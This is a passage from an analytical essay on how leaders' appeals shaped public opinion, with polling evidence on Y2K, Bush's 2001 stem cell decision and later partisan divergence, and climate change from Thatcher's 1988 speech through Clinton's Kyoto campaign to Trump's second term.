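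The fixed date helped as well. Officials could count the systems that still needed repair and report the number every three months. Anyone who exaggerated or dismissed the danger would risk embarrassment on a known day. Few other technological risks come with such a date, and a climate forecast can go untested for decades.

On January 1, 2000, very little went wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, says the United States had spent about $100 billion on the problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. The committee counted hundreds of faults, including late Medicare payments and a problem with a spy satellite system, but no serious disruption. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts had expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machinery to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests suggested a failure rate of about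 0.001 percent.

The worst predictions proved wrong, but this did not show how much damage the repairs had prevented. Countries that had done far less also had few problems, which surprised the committee. Koskinen said this was because they depended less on computers and could copy solutions others had already found, according to the Office of International Information Programs (2000). The committee judged that the effort had been justified, and most of the public agreed at the time. On January 2, 63 percent credited the repair effort for the lack of problems, and 32 percent thought the problems had not been serious to begin with, according to CBS News' *Poll* (2000).

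A leader whose warning leads to successful repairs may later seem to have exaggerated. In a more recent YouGov poll of Americans aged 30 and over, 57 percent said people had been too concerned about the bug, and 25 percent thought the level of concern had been right.

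## Embryonic stem cell research

Unlike the Year 2000 bug, embryonic stem cell research, which George W. Bush addressed in August 2001, raised a moral dispute as well as a practical one. Stem cells maintain and repair the body's tissues. Scientists had worked with adult stem cells since the 1960s but first isolated stem cells from human embryos in 1998, as Matthew Nisbet (2004) explains in *Public opinion about stem cell research and human cloning*. Embryonic cells have not yet specialized, so researchers hoped to turn them into tissue for treating diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal cord injuries. Taking the cells destroys the embryo, a cluster of cells about five days old that is often left over from fertility treatment. Opponents, including the Catholic Church, held that this ended a human life. Supporters answered that clinics usually threw such embryos away and that the research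 might save people who were already ill.

### Bush's address

As a candidate, Bush had promised to end federal funding for the research. On August 9, 2001, he spoke from his Texas ranch for about ten minutes in prime time. In *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research*, Bush (2001) gave both sides of the argument, quoting a researcher who thought the cells were not yet an individual and an ethicist who called that a callous rationalization. He said private laboratories had already created more than 60 stem cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep renewing themselves. He would allow federal funding for research on these lines, "where the life and death decision has already been made", but not for research that required destroying more embryos.

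Gallup polled before and after the speech. The figures below are percentages from Gallup's *Americans' Views on Stem Cell Research*, except those for the night of the speech, which are from Moore's *Instant Reaction*.

| | July 10–11 | Aug 3–5 | Aug 9 | Aug 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the debate very or somewhat closely | 38 | 55 | – | 57 |
| Consider the issue very or somewhat important | – | 62 | – | 78 |
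| Say the research is morally wrong | 54 | – | – | 49 |
| Say it is not morally wrong | 39 | – | – | 47 |
| Approve of Bush's decision | – | – | 50 | 60 |
| Disapprove of Bush's decision | – | – | 25 | 34 |

Most of the rise in attention came before the speech, while Bush was still deciding. Ten other pollsters were asking about stem cells that summer, and the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation, which supported funding, advertised its own poll results in newspapers shortly before he spoke, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Knowing the Public Mind*. The share of people following the debate very closely fell from 18 to 12 percent over the week of the speech. The speech may have done more to raise the issue's importance to the public, since the 16-point rise is well outside the margin of error.

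*Framing science* (Nisbet, Brossard and Kroepsch, 2003) traced coverage in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1975 to 2001, and examined how the amount of attention and the choice of sources varied with the stage the issue had reached in science, politics and policy. In the years before Bush's decision, reporters relied heavily on dramatic stories, which both sides readily supplied. His pending decision gave reporters a contest with an end date. Public interest peaked in the summer of the decision, and then other issues took over, according to Ohio State University's *As Stem-Cell Debate Heats Up, Public Still Uninformed And Undecided* (2004). The media hardly mentioned the subject between 2002 and Ronald Reagan's death in June 2004. Bush's decision therefore set the agenda for about as long as the State of the Union addresses that Cohen studied did.

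Approval of the decision rose by 10 points in three days and disapproval rose by 9, because most of the people who had no opinion on the first night had formed one by the weekend. Among people with an opinion, approval fell from 67 percent on the first night to 64 percent by the weekend, so the rise in overall approval is not good evidence of persuasion.

Party made a larger difference. Republican approval rose from 63 to 79 percent, while Democratic approval fell from 50 to 42 percent and Democratic disapproval rose from 29 to 52 percent. The first poll reached only 581 people on a single night, so the figures for each party are rough, but a 23-point rise in disapproval is too large to be chance. The Ipsos poll *American's Reaction to Stem Cell Research* found somewhat more agreement, with 62 percent of the public and 51 percent of Democrats approving by August 12.

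People who watched the speech were more likely to approve of the decision than those who did not. On the night, 73 percent of viewers approved and 20 percent disapproved, compared with 40 and 28 percent of everyone else. The two groups had a similar mix of party supporters, so Moore attributed the difference to watching Bush explain himself. Part of the difference was that a third of the non-viewers had no opinion. By the weekend the gap in approval had shrunk from 33 points to 11. The share who said they had seen some of the speech had grown from 32 to 45 percent, so some people had probably seen only clips or misremembered.

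Bush's own job approval showed no measurable gain, moving from 55 percent before the address to 57 percent after it, according to Gallup's *Bush's Ratings Little Affected by Stem Cell Decision* (2001).

### Approving of the compromise

People could approve of Bush's decision without agreeing with him about the research. A few days before he spoke, 55 percent of the public wanted the government to fund research on leftover embryos from fertility clinics, and 40 percent did not. Bush refused to fund it, and 60 percent approved of his decision. If opinions held steady that week, at least 15 percent of the public wanted this funding but approved of the decision to withhold it. Many people probably thought the compromise was reasonable even though they would have preferred a different one.

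Pollsters reached different conclusions about what critics of the ban wanted. Ipsos reported that most of them wanted no restrictions, while Gallup found that 56 percent thought the ban was not strict enough and 36 percent thought it was too strict. Some people may have been unsure what the ban covered.

The only question about the research itself that Gallup asked both before and after the speech was whether it was morally wrong. The share who saw nothing morally wrong with it rose by 8 percentage points between July and August. Gallup introduced the question differently each time, and the interval included a month of other news as well as the speech. If the speech contributed to the rise, it made people more comfortable with research that Bush had called the leading edge of "a series of moral hazards".

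In a 2006 column for Big Think, Nisbet recalled that surveys in the two weeks after the speech consistently put approval of the decision between 50 and 60 percent, even as scientists and newspapers questioned whether the existing lines were good enough.

### What the wording did

In July 2001, 57 percent of people told Gallup that they did not know enough to say whether the government should fund embryonic stem cell research, while 30 percent said it should and 13 percent said it should not. The interviewer then read them a few sentences about where the embryos came from and which diseases scientists hoped to treat, and asked again. This time 54 percent were in favor and 39 percent against, which left about 7 percent without an opinion.

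Nisbet's 2004 review covered more than 150 polls on stem cells and cloning, including two that advocacy groups commissioned in 2001. A diabetes foundation's question described extra embryos "donated to research" and named eight diseases or injuries that the cells might help to cure, and 65 percent supported the research. The National Council of Catholic Bishops asked about experiments that would destroy live human embryos at the expense of federal taxpayers, and 70 percent opposed paying for them. Nisbet compared the two and concluded that public opinion was soft enough that either side could win it over. In Zaller's terms, each question supplied the considerations that people used to answer it.

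People did not learn much in the following years. Gallup's *Stem Cell Veto Contrary to Public Opinion* cites a 2005 Virginia Commonwealth University survey in which 22 percent said they were very clear about the differences between the main kinds of stem cell research, and 43 percent could not say which kind was most promising. News coverage may have added to the confusion. Nisbet told the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, that 30 percent of stem cell coverage in 2002 was about cloning, which most Americans disliked.

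The bishops kept polling on the subject until at least 2010. Support for federal funding of embryonic research in their polls was highest in August 2004, at 43 percent, according to USCCB's *Americans Continue to Oppose Tax Funding for Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2010).

### How the parties moved apart

Since May 2002, Gallup has asked every year whether medical research using stem cells from human embryos is morally acceptable. The totals in the table come from Gallup's *Stem Cell Research*. The party figures, which include independents who lean toward a party, come from Carroll's *Party Lines Shape Views of What's Morally Acceptable* and Gallup's *Republicans Move to the Right on Several Moral Issues*.

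| May of | Everyone (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 52 | 52 | 54 | 2 |
| 2004 | 54 | – | 58 | – |
| 2005 | 60 | 49 | 72 | 23 |
| 2008 | 62 | 50 | 74 | 24 |
| 2009 | 57 | 41 | 74 | 33 |

Nine months after Bush's address, the parties hardly differed on the morality of the research. Democrats' views then shifted sharply, mostly in one year, while Republicans stayed near 50 percent until after Bush left office. If Democrats had been reacting against Bush's own position, their views would probably have started to shift in 2001 or 2002.

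The 2004 presidential campaign fits the timing better. Republican leaders had disagreed about funding in 2001, and *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* (Nisbet and Markowitz, 2014) cites analyses that found no significant effect of party on support for it between 2001 and 2003, after accounting for religion and other differences. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, then campaigned on lifting Bush's restrictions. Researchers surveyed the same 425 voters in September 2004 and again after a presidential debate in October. The share who knew Kerry favored funding rose from 43 to 68 percent, and the share who knew Bush opposed it rose from 58 to 68 percent. More people already knew Bush's position, so the campaign mainly taught voters where the Democrats stood.

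Kerry had the more popular position. In October, 53 percent thought he would handle the issue better and 33 percent preferred Bush (McMurray 2004, *Stem Cells Divide Republicans and Democrats*). The New Atlantis (2007), in an article hostile to the campaign for funding, judged that it had not moved many voters. Opinion on the research could still have changed, as in the cases Lenz studied.

The parties split less suddenly over funding than over morality. Shortly before Bush's 2001 address, Democrats already favored funding research on leftover embryos by 32 points and Republicans opposed it by 11. In October 2004, Gallup found that 76 percent of Democrats wanted looser restrictions or none. By May 2005 only 60 percent did, although more Democrats than ever thought the research was morally acceptable. The height of the 2004 campaign may have temporarily raised Democratic support for looser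 restrictions, which Kerry had promised.

### The vetoes and Obama's order

In July 2006 Bush used the first veto of his presidency to stop a bill that would have expanded funding. Gallup found that 36 percent of the public approved and 58 percent disapproved. An NBC/Wall Street Journal poll put approval at 32 percent, according to Big Think's *Where Does the Public Stand on a Likely Bush Veto*. Bush was defending the policy that 60 percent had approved in 2001, but the drop in approval may not mean that people had turned against it, because Gallup described the policy differently each time. In 2001 it told people that Bush would allow some funding, and in 2006 that he had blocked more of it. The 58 percent who disapproved of the veto were close to the 55 percent who had wanted funding for research on leftover embryos before he first spoke.

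Bush's supporters approved of his decisions more than they adopted his view. Among Republicans, 79 percent approved of the 2001 compromise and 61 percent approved of the first veto. When Congress passed a similar bill in 2007, half of Republicans wanted a second veto and 44 percent did not. Between 2005 and 2007, the share of Republicans who wanted looser restrictions rose from 36 to 45 percent, even though Bush was campaigning against loosening them. With about 300 Republicans in each poll, the margin of error for such a change is about 8 points, so Republicans were probably moving away from him on funding. *President's power to frame stem cell views limited* (2010), a study of news coverage and public opinion in the three years before the first veto, also found that a top-down model of communication did not fit the evidence.

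The share of Americans as a whole who accepted the research rose under Bush, from 52 percent in 2002 to 64 percent in 2007. Opinion on his policy changed less. The share who wanted looser restrictions or none was 55 percent in 2004, 53 percent in 2005, 60 percent in 2007 and 52 percent in February 2009. The bishops' polls, despite their different wording, also showed no lasting growth in support for funding. The public never came to support Bush's restrictions, but opposition to them did not grow steadily either.

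Barack Obama revoked Bush's policy on March 9, 2009. Federal money could then support research on newer lines, but not the extraction of cells from embryos, according to ReligionLink's *Obama orders changes on stem cell policy*. In a poll taken on March 8 and 9, most people agreed with his decision and 38 percent did not, according to The Hill's *Majority back Obama decision on stem cells*. Ten days after the order, Pew Research Center's *Support for Health Care Overhaul, But It's Not 1993* (2009) still described views of the research as stable.

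By May, however, the share of Republicans who found the research morally acceptable had fallen from 50 to 41 percent in a year. The fall is probably real, because Gallup's party groups usually contain about 450 people, which gives a margin of error of about 6.5 points for such a change. It could be a backlash against Obama, but Republicans became more conservative on several moral questions that year. Their acceptance of divorce, on which Obama had issued no order, fell by 12 points. That figure only returned to its usual level, though, while the stem cell figure was the lowest since Gallup began asking, so the order may still have had an effect. In 2012 acceptance of the research was 44 percent among Republicans and 72 percent among Democrats, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *America* (2012).

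### Other explanations

At first, religion divided opinion more than party did. In May 2003, 38 percent of weekly churchgoers and 67 percent of people who seldom went to church found the research acceptable, while supporters of the parties hardly differed, according to Gallup's *Medicine Meets Morality in Stem Cell Debate*. Three years later, approval of Bush's veto was 26 points higher among weekly churchgoers than among people who seldom or never attended, but 42 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Naming the president in a question widens the gap between parties, but religious belief changes slowly and can hardly explain why Democrats moved 14 points in a year.

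Nisbet and Markowitz think general beliefs about science mattered more than party. They combined eight VCU surveys from 2002 to 2010, with about 8,000 people in all, and predicted support for embryonic stem cell research from religion, education, ideology and views on abortion. Adding party improved the model's fit by 44 on the chi-squared scale. Adding two beliefs about scientific research improved it by a further 470. One was that research neglects morality and causes problems, and the other was that it improves people's lives. In their model, the drop in support between people who strongly disagreed and people who strongly agreed that research causes problems was about three times the drop between Democrats and Republicans.

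This comparison probably understates the influence of party. The researchers had accounted for whether people were liberal or conservative, which overlaps heavily with party, and their average included the early years, before the parties had diverged. People who disliked destroying embryos may also have concluded from this dispute that scientists neglect morality. And the beliefs explain who supported the research better than they explain why support changed. The researchers divided the public into four groups by these beliefs, and support rose in all four between 2002 and 2010, including from 27 to 51 percent in the most pessimistic group.

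News coverage could explain a rise that broad, because newspapers and television emphasized medical progress and quoted many more advocates of the research than opponents. But most people were not following the science closely. When a prominent South Korean researcher was found to have faked his stem cell results, only 7 percent of Americans followed the story very closely. Acceptance was 60 percent in May 2005, before the scandal, and 61 percent in May 2006, after it. Good news about cures should also have reached Republicans, but they were no more likely to find the research acceptable in 2008 than in 2002.

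Celebrities are a more likely influence, at least for 2004. After Reagan died with Alzheimer's disease, his widow, Nancy, called for fewer restrictions, as did the paralyzed actor Christopher Reeve until he died in October. In that September's survey, 53 percent favored the research, up from 47 percent a year earlier (VCU 2004). Reeve's death came too late to affect that figure. Gallup's total had not changed by early May, so the rise probably began over the summer, when Reagan's death and Kerry's campaign were both in the news. However, Democrats were the ones who changed in Gallup's polls, while a Republican president's widow might have been expected to sway Republicans most.

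A thermostatic response does not fit the polling well. Bush's funding rules stayed the same from 2001 until he left office, so under Wlezien's model any change in demand for looser rules had to reflect a change in what people wanted. Obama's order loosened the rules and would have tested the model, but Gallup last asked its funding question two weeks before he signed it. Gallup's moral question does not measure demand for more or less of a policy, and acceptance fell that spring only among Republicans.

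Acceptance of the research peaked at 66 percent in 2018 and 2020. In May 2026 it was 59 percent, down from 63 percent a year earlier and the lowest since 2012. That four-point fall is within the margin of error, and it came as Americans also became less accepting of birth control, gambling and having a baby outside marriage. A nine-point drop among independents accounts for much of the decline. Seventeen years after Obama's order ended the dispute over Bush's policy, the parties are still at least 24 points apart, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

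## Climate change

Margaret Thatcher warned about climate change in 1988, before the British parties had taken sides on it. Her speech shows how hard it is to credit a leader with a change in public concern that was already under way. Bill Clinton campaigned on the issue in 1997 against organized opposition. Surveys taken around his campaign are the clearest example of Democrats and Republicans moving apart while the national totals hardly changed.

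### Thatcher's speech

On September 27, 1988, Thatcher, a former research chemist who had been prime minister since 1979, spoke after dinner to the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science. She said in *Speech to the Royal Society (climate change)* that humanity might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". She discussed greenhouse gases, the newly discovered hole in the ozone layer and acid rain, and called for more research into cause and effect. She announced no new limits on carbon dioxide. An early draft had suggested a worldwide levy on fuel prices, but the finance minister, Nigel Lawson, insisted that her office delete it, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988*.

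Hardly anyone saw Thatcher give the speech, because no television crews came to film it. Her office had expected them to bring the lighting, so she read her text by candlelight. BBC radio reported part of the speech the next morning. Any effect on the public therefore had to come mainly through the press and other politicians.

British newspapers did change how they covered the subject. *Cultural Circuits of Climate Change in U.K. Broadsheet Newspapers, 1985–2003* (Carvalho and Burgess, 2005) draws on 5,910 articles from the Guardian, the Independent, the Times and their Sunday papers, and calls the speech the turning point. Before it, reporters relied almost entirely on scientists, wrote little about the consequences of warming and did not ask who was responsible. Afterwards they often described climate change as a major danger. The Independent had largely ignored the problem, but in October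 it ran a front-page forecast of global floods and a temperature rise well above what most scientists then expected.

Kenny (2022), in *The Changing Prioritization of Environmental Protection in Britain*, reports that the number of British news articles mentioning the greenhouse effect or global warming also rose, from 30 in 1987 to 275 in 1988 and 1,538 in 1989. These are yearly counts, so they don't show how much of the 1988 increase came before September.

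Other events were also pushing climate change into the news. In the summer of 1988 North America had extreme heat and drought, and the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that the greenhouse effect had arrived. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, was founded the same year. *From climate science to climate politics* (Jaspal and Nerlich) adds that American and Soviet leaders were publicly treating the problem as important. In Britain a virus killed about half the seal population, and the Karin B, a ship carrying toxic waste, made headlines. The Exxon Valdez oil spill followed in March 1989, and in June the Green Party won 15 percent of the British vote for the European Parliament.

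Thatcher cannot have caused all of this. McKay and Mouhot point out in *The Green Breakthrough of 1989* that the Greens also did unusually well that year in France and Italy. They describe a loop in which journalists covered whatever interested politicians, and politicians took up whatever journalists covered. A prime minister can strengthen such a loop, but this one was already running when Thatcher joined it. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation says she was looking for new issues in 1988 and trying to anticipate shifts in the national mood. According to a document published by the Foundation (1989), Jonathon Porritt, who ran the campaign group Friends of the Earth, thought the scientific evidence had moved her. He also thought she was under pressure at home over waste and the green belt, the protected countryside around cities.

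No poll can show how much the speech changed public opinion. The obvious measure of salience is the polling firm MORI's monthly question about the most important issues facing Britain, but it began only in late 1988. Kenny pieced together an older series of polls in which people chose between protecting the environment and economic growth. Support for the environment rose throughout the 1980s, but the last poll in the series before the speech was in May 1985 and the next was in October and November 1988. Any change between those polls could also reflect other events, including the nuclear accident at Chernobyl.

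The concern did not last, and press coverage fell sharply in 1991. Carvalho and Burgess attribute the fall to recession, editors' fatigue with the subject and the lack of any significant statement on climate change by a political leader that year. Thatcher had left office in November 1990. The Independent later wrote that the green wave began to collapse soon after house prices did. The share of people naming the environment as a major issue was 2 percent in September 2012. It did not return to its July 1990 level until October 2019, when it reached 21 percent, according to Circular Online's *Environmental anxiety hits highest level since 1990*.

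Thatcher did not turn climate change into a party issue. Kenny found that in British polls from the 1980s, putting the environment first was linked to education but not to politics. The views of left and right diverged only in recent years, as politicians' views did too. Thatcher raising the issue as a Conservative leader may have helped prevent an early split, although the other parties were also becoming greener.

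She was less successful with conservative journalists. The Times, which was loyal to her government, at first printed alarming forecasts. It became skeptical within weeks, once it was clear that cutting emissions would require economic and social change. In May and June 1990 its sister paper, the Sunday Times, published two editorials titled "Greenhousemongers". Carvalho and Burgess conclude that the papers' commitment to free markets outweighed their loyalty to her.

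### Clinton's campaign before Kyoto

In December 1997 governments met in Kyoto, Japan, to agree on a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions. The US Senate, which must approve treaties, had voted 95 to 0 in July against signing any agreement that bound rich countries but not poorer ones. To win public support for the treaty, the Clinton administration had begun a campaign on October 6 with a televised White House conference, where scientists, officials and business leaders discussed the problem. Clinton and Al Gore argued that scientists now agreed the danger was real, while many prominent Republicans expressed doubt.

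Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, measured opinion before and after the campaign. Interviewers from Ohio State University telephoned 688 randomly chosen adults between September 17 and October 5, then asked a new sample of 725 the same questions between December 20 and February 13, after the Kyoto meeting. The researchers weighted both samples to match the population and worded the questions so that neither side's view sounded more acceptable.

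The campaign received heavy news coverage. The researchers found 214 newspaper stories and 12 television stories on global warming between July and September, and 519 newspaper stories and 224 television stories between October and December. Most of the later stories helped the president's case. On television, 79 percent included someone asserting that global warming existed, and 8 percent included someone doubting it.

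Some of this reached people. The share who remembered seeing a television story in recent months rose from 38 to 50 percent, and the share who had thought about global warming a lot or a moderate amount rose from 54 to 65 percent. People did not feel they knew more about global warming, but they answered more quickly when asked whether it would be good or bad, which suggests their opinions had become firmer.

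Their views changed much less. The table gives the percentages for the whole public.

| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The world's temperature has probably been rising | 77 | 79 |
| It will rise in future if nothing is done | 74 | 75 |
| Global warming would be bad | 61 | 58 |
| It is likely to be a very or extremely serious national problem | 33 | 32 |
| The US government should do a great deal or quite a bit about it | 59 | 57 |
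| The government should limit air pollution from businesses | 88 | 91 |
| Countries that receive US aid should have to cut pollution | 71 | 80 |
| Would pay higher utility bills to cut pollution | 77 | 72 |

The margin of error for a change between these two surveys is 3 to 5 points, depending on the question. Only the changes in the last two rows clearly exceed it. People became keener on making other countries act and less keen on paying for action themselves.

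Clinton and Gore's central argument in the autumn of 1997, that scientists agreed about global warming, may have lost ground. *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming* (Krosnick and Visser, 1998), an earlier report on the same surveys, found that the share of people who thought scientists disagreed a lot about whether global warming was happening rose from 60 to 67 percent. The public argument over whether scientists agreed may itself have looked like evidence that they did not.

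The campaign did not raise the issue's salience much either. Krosnick and Visser thought that moving global warming up the list of national priorities was perhaps the administration's most important goal, but the share of people calling it a very or extremely serious problem stayed at about a third. Pew Research Center's *Americans Support Action on Global Warming* (1997) reported that in mid-November, in the middle of the campaign, only 9 percent of the public were following the debate over global warming policy very closely, and 24 percent fairly closely. One percent named the environment as the country's most important problem.

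### How the parties moved apart

These totals stayed steady, but opinion among Democrats and Republicans was changing. The next table shows the percentage of each party's strong supporters who held each of four of the views.

| View | Strong Democrats, before → after | Strong Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature has been rising | 73 → 87 | 68 → 69 | 5 → 18 |
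| It will rise in future | 75 → 77 | 66 → 55 | 9 → 22 |
| Limit air pollution from businesses | 88 → 94 | 84 → 80 | 4 → 14 |
| Require aid recipients to cut pollution | 74 → 84 | 67 → 70 | 7 → 14 |

The gap grew on all four questions, by an average of 11 points. About three-quarters of that growth came from Democrats moving toward Clinton, so it reflected a Democratic rally more than a Republican backlash. Strong Republicans moved clearly away from him on only one question, whether temperatures would rise in future. They moved slightly away from him on limiting business pollution and slightly toward him on the other two questions.

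The dispute mostly changed what people believed would happen. Krosnick and Visser report that the share of strong Republicans who expected none of six harms, such as water shortages or more storms, rose from 11 to 27 percent, while among strong Democrats it fell from 15 to 4 percent. But on whether global warming would be bad, the parties differed by only 3 points before the campaign and 6 after it.

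The partisan gap widened most among people who said they knew least about global warming. Among those who said they knew little or nothing, the gap over whether temperatures had been rising grew from 1 to 20 percentage points, according to Resources, the magazine of the research institute that sponsored the surveys. Among those who said they knew more, it grew from 9 to 11. This fits poorly with Zaller's model, in which the best-informed people usually respond most strongly to their party. The discrepancy may arise because Zaller measures attention to politics in general. A loyal Democrat can follow politics closely without knowing much about the climate, and so hear Clinton's message but have few views of their own that would lead them to reject it.

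### What the surveys can establish

The surveys have weaknesses, but they are unusually good evidence because the researchers were ready before the campaign began and repeated their questions word for word.

The samples were separate, so they cannot show who changed their minds. Some people may have changed party to match their climate views, as panel studies showed others doing over abortion in the 1990s. That would also have widened the gap.

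The party groups were also small. If each survey included about 100 strong supporters of each party, a reasonable guess for samples of 700, the margin of error for a change in the gap between them is about 17 points, and the largest change was 13. The 14-point rise among strong Democrats would just exceed its margin of 11, while the 11-point fall among strong Republicans would be within its margin of 13 or 14. The gap among people who knew little is based on even fewer interviews. The evidence for polarization is stronger than any single comparison because the gap widened on all four questions in the table, but the same people answered all four, so they are not independent tests.

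Krosnick and colleagues also argue that the campaign succeeded in another way, by raising the share of people who called global warming extremely important to them personally from 9 to 11 percent. They describe this as more than 5 million new people likely to write to their representatives or give money to a cause. They report the rise as statistically significant, but by the ordinary formula for two samples of this size, the margin of error is about 3 points, so chance could easily account for it. In the 1998 report, the change was from 8 to 11 percent and the number was 7.5 million, which shows how much the estimate depends on rounding.

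A bigger difficulty is that businesses, advocacy groups, radio hosts and Republican politicians were also trying to influence the public, the first two through paid advertisements. The surveys measure the combined effect. A strong Republican who came to doubt that temperatures would rise may have been rejecting Clinton, believing an advertisement or following a Republican senator, and the surveys cannot distinguish between these. They also cannot show what would have happened if Clinton had spoken unopposed, or if he had stayed silent while industry advertised.

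The Lewinsky scandal broke in January 1998, while interviewers were still calling people for the second survey, and gave Democrats a reason to defend Clinton and Republicans another reason to distrust him. The researchers published no comparison showing whether the parties also moved apart that winter on an issue Clinton had not campaigned on. If the parties did, part of the growth in the gap was unrelated to climate change.

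Pew Research Center's November poll offers a partial check for a single date. It found that 18 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats worried a great deal about global warming, and that 47 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats thought the United States should join other countries in setting environmental standards. These gaps were modest. About 70 percent of each party disagreed with the White House on a question that mattered for the treaty, saying that poor countries should make the same changes as rich ones.

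Large majorities already shared Clinton's view of climate change before he began appealing to the public about it. That made it a sensible issue to choose by Canes-Wrone's account of when presidents gain from public appeals. But the public agreed with him more about the problem than about the Kyoto Protocol, and he never submitted the treaty to the Senate for approval.

### Who drove the later divide

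The gap between the parties kept growing after Kyoto. *The Politicization of Climate Change* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) tracks Democrats' and Republicans' answers to Gallup's yearly question about whether the effects of global warming have already begun. In 2001 about 60 percent of Democrats and about half of Republicans said they had. By 2010 the figures were about 70 and 30 percent. This time Republicans' views shifted more than Democrats' did.

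In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) attribute changes in American concern partly to politicians of both parties. They combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of public concern, then tested whether it rose and fell with extreme weather, new scientific information, press coverage, the economy, campaign groups and signals from politicians. The political signals were actions by members of Congress, including public statements by Democrats and votes by Republicans. Political signals and the economy had the largest effects. Democratic statements went with higher concern, and Republican votes against environmental measures went with lower concern. Extreme weather had no effect on overall concern.

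Carmichael and Brulle (2017), in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, extended this work to cover 2001 to 2013. They used path analysis, which estimates several links in a chain at once, to measure how politicians influence the public both directly and through press coverage. In their account, press coverage matters, but the amount of coverage depends a good deal on what politicians do. A head of government who wants the public to worry about a risk would do best to get the legislature arguing for action, because members of Congress keep the subject in the news after the leader's speech.

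This evidence has two limits. The index covers the whole public, so it can help explain why national concern rose or fell but not why the parties diverged. Politicians may also talk about the climate more when they see concern rising, as Thatcher seems to have done. Comparing the order of events from quarter to quarter reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, concentrate on Republican voters, whose views changed most. They argue that many of these voters formed their position by hearing Democratic politicians and reacting against them. The usual explanation is that Republican politicians and industry-funded groups taught Republican voters to doubt climate science, but Merkley and Stecula doubted that voters had heard enough from those sources early enough. They analyzed several decades of news coverage to find out which politicians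 appeared and what positions they took, and compared the results with trends in public skepticism. Democratic politicians appeared often and clearly favored action, while Republican messages were less common and more mixed. Gore is the obvious example of a Democrat whom Republican voters could react against. He was the party's presidential candidate in 2000, and in 2006 he became the best-known campaigner on climate change through the film *An Inconvenient Truth*.

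The two accounts agree that party signals matter, and they are partly compatible, because the national index can still rise if Democratic statements make Democrats and independents more concerned and Republicans less so. They disagree about the role of Republican leaders. Carmichael and Brulle argue that Republican opposition in Congress lowers concern in its own right, while Merkley and Stecula argue that Republican voters needed few cues from their own leaders because they were reacting to Democratic support for action.

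Recent history does not clearly show whether Republican voters became more skeptical about climate change by following their own party's leaders or by rejecting the Democrats' position. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, supported a limit on emissions, which suggests that these voters were not simply copying their party's most prominent figure. But in 2009 only eight Republicans in the House of Representatives voted for a Democratic bill that would have imposed a limit. From then on, Republican voters who rejected the Democrats' position were also agreeing with most of their own party's leaders.

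*The Great Divide* (2017), by Carmichael, Brulle and Jennifer Huxster, gives Merkley and Stecula some support. It tracked Democrats and Republicans separately from 2001 to 2014. Coverage in liberal media appeared to make Republicans less concerned, and conservative media reinforced the views their audiences already had. Major scientific reports raised concern among Democrats but had no effect on Republicans. If the backlash is real, one speech by a president can raise average concern and also make agreement between the parties harder.

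British experience is consistent with this. The best-known early advocate there was a Conservative prime minister, and Kenny describes narrow party differences as late as 2005. The differences had widened notably by 2011, after the Conservatives entered a coalition government and began to give the environment lower priority. This timing fits supporters following their own party's leaders better than it fits a reaction against the other side. However, Britain and the United States differ in many other ways, including how much fossil fuel they produce, so the comparison cannot decide the question.

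### Trump's reversal

President Trump has campaigned against climate policy and dismantled much of it, so his presidency is a test of whether a leader can reduce public concern about climate change. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, he ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which countries set their own emissions targets. That July his administration proposed repealing a 2009 government finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for most federal limits on emissions.

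If people mainly followed the president, concern should have fallen after Trump returned to office, at least among Republicans. A thermostatic response would instead have raised demand for action. In Gallup's first annual environment poll after his return, in March 2025, 48 percent of Americans expected global warming to pose a serious threat to them or their way of life in their lifetime. That was the highest figure since Gallup first asked the question in 1997, though only slightly above earlier peaks. Democrats remained far more likely than Republicans to expect such a threat, and two months was too short for the new policies to have had much effect.

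Concern had also risen when Trump first took office. The share of people who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 37 percent in March 2016 to 45 percent in March 2017, more than chance would normally produce. But it had already risen by 5 points the year before, while Barack Obama was tightening emissions rules, so a reaction against Trump can explain only part of the increase. Worry is also an imperfect test of the thermostat, which concerns how much more policy people want. National concern did not fall when Trump took office in either term.

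## How party loyalty changes a leader's influence

Clinton's supporters and opponents grew more divided over global warming in 1997, but surveys could not separate his influence from that of advertisers, radio hosts and senators. Experiments can, because researchers decide who hears the leader's view. Political scientists have run many such experiments since then, and have also followed voters whose parties suddenly changed policy.

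### Why one speech can attract and repel

Judging a policy takes time, and knowing who supports it is a quick substitute. A voter can treat a president's endorsement as evidence about the policy, but what it tells her depends on what she thinks of the president. In terms of probability,

odds after = odds before × (chance he backs a good policy ÷ chance he backs a bad one)

where a good policy is one that would suit her. Take a supporter who thinks the president would back 70 percent of the policies that suit her and 30 percent of those that don't. If she gave a policy an even chance of being good before he endorsed it, she now gives it 70 percent. An opponent who thinks the reverse of him goes from 50 to 30 percent. Someone who thinks his endorsements are no better than a coin toss stays at 50. All three have reasoned correctly from what they believed, and the endorsement has opened a 40-point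 gap between the supporter and the opponent.

Loyalty can also work without any such reasoning. People like to agree with their own side, and they may look harder for faults in an argument from the other side, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge either a generous or a harsh welfare plan. When he told them which party supported the plan, they mostly sided with their own party, whatever the plan contained. They also denied that the party's position had influenced them.

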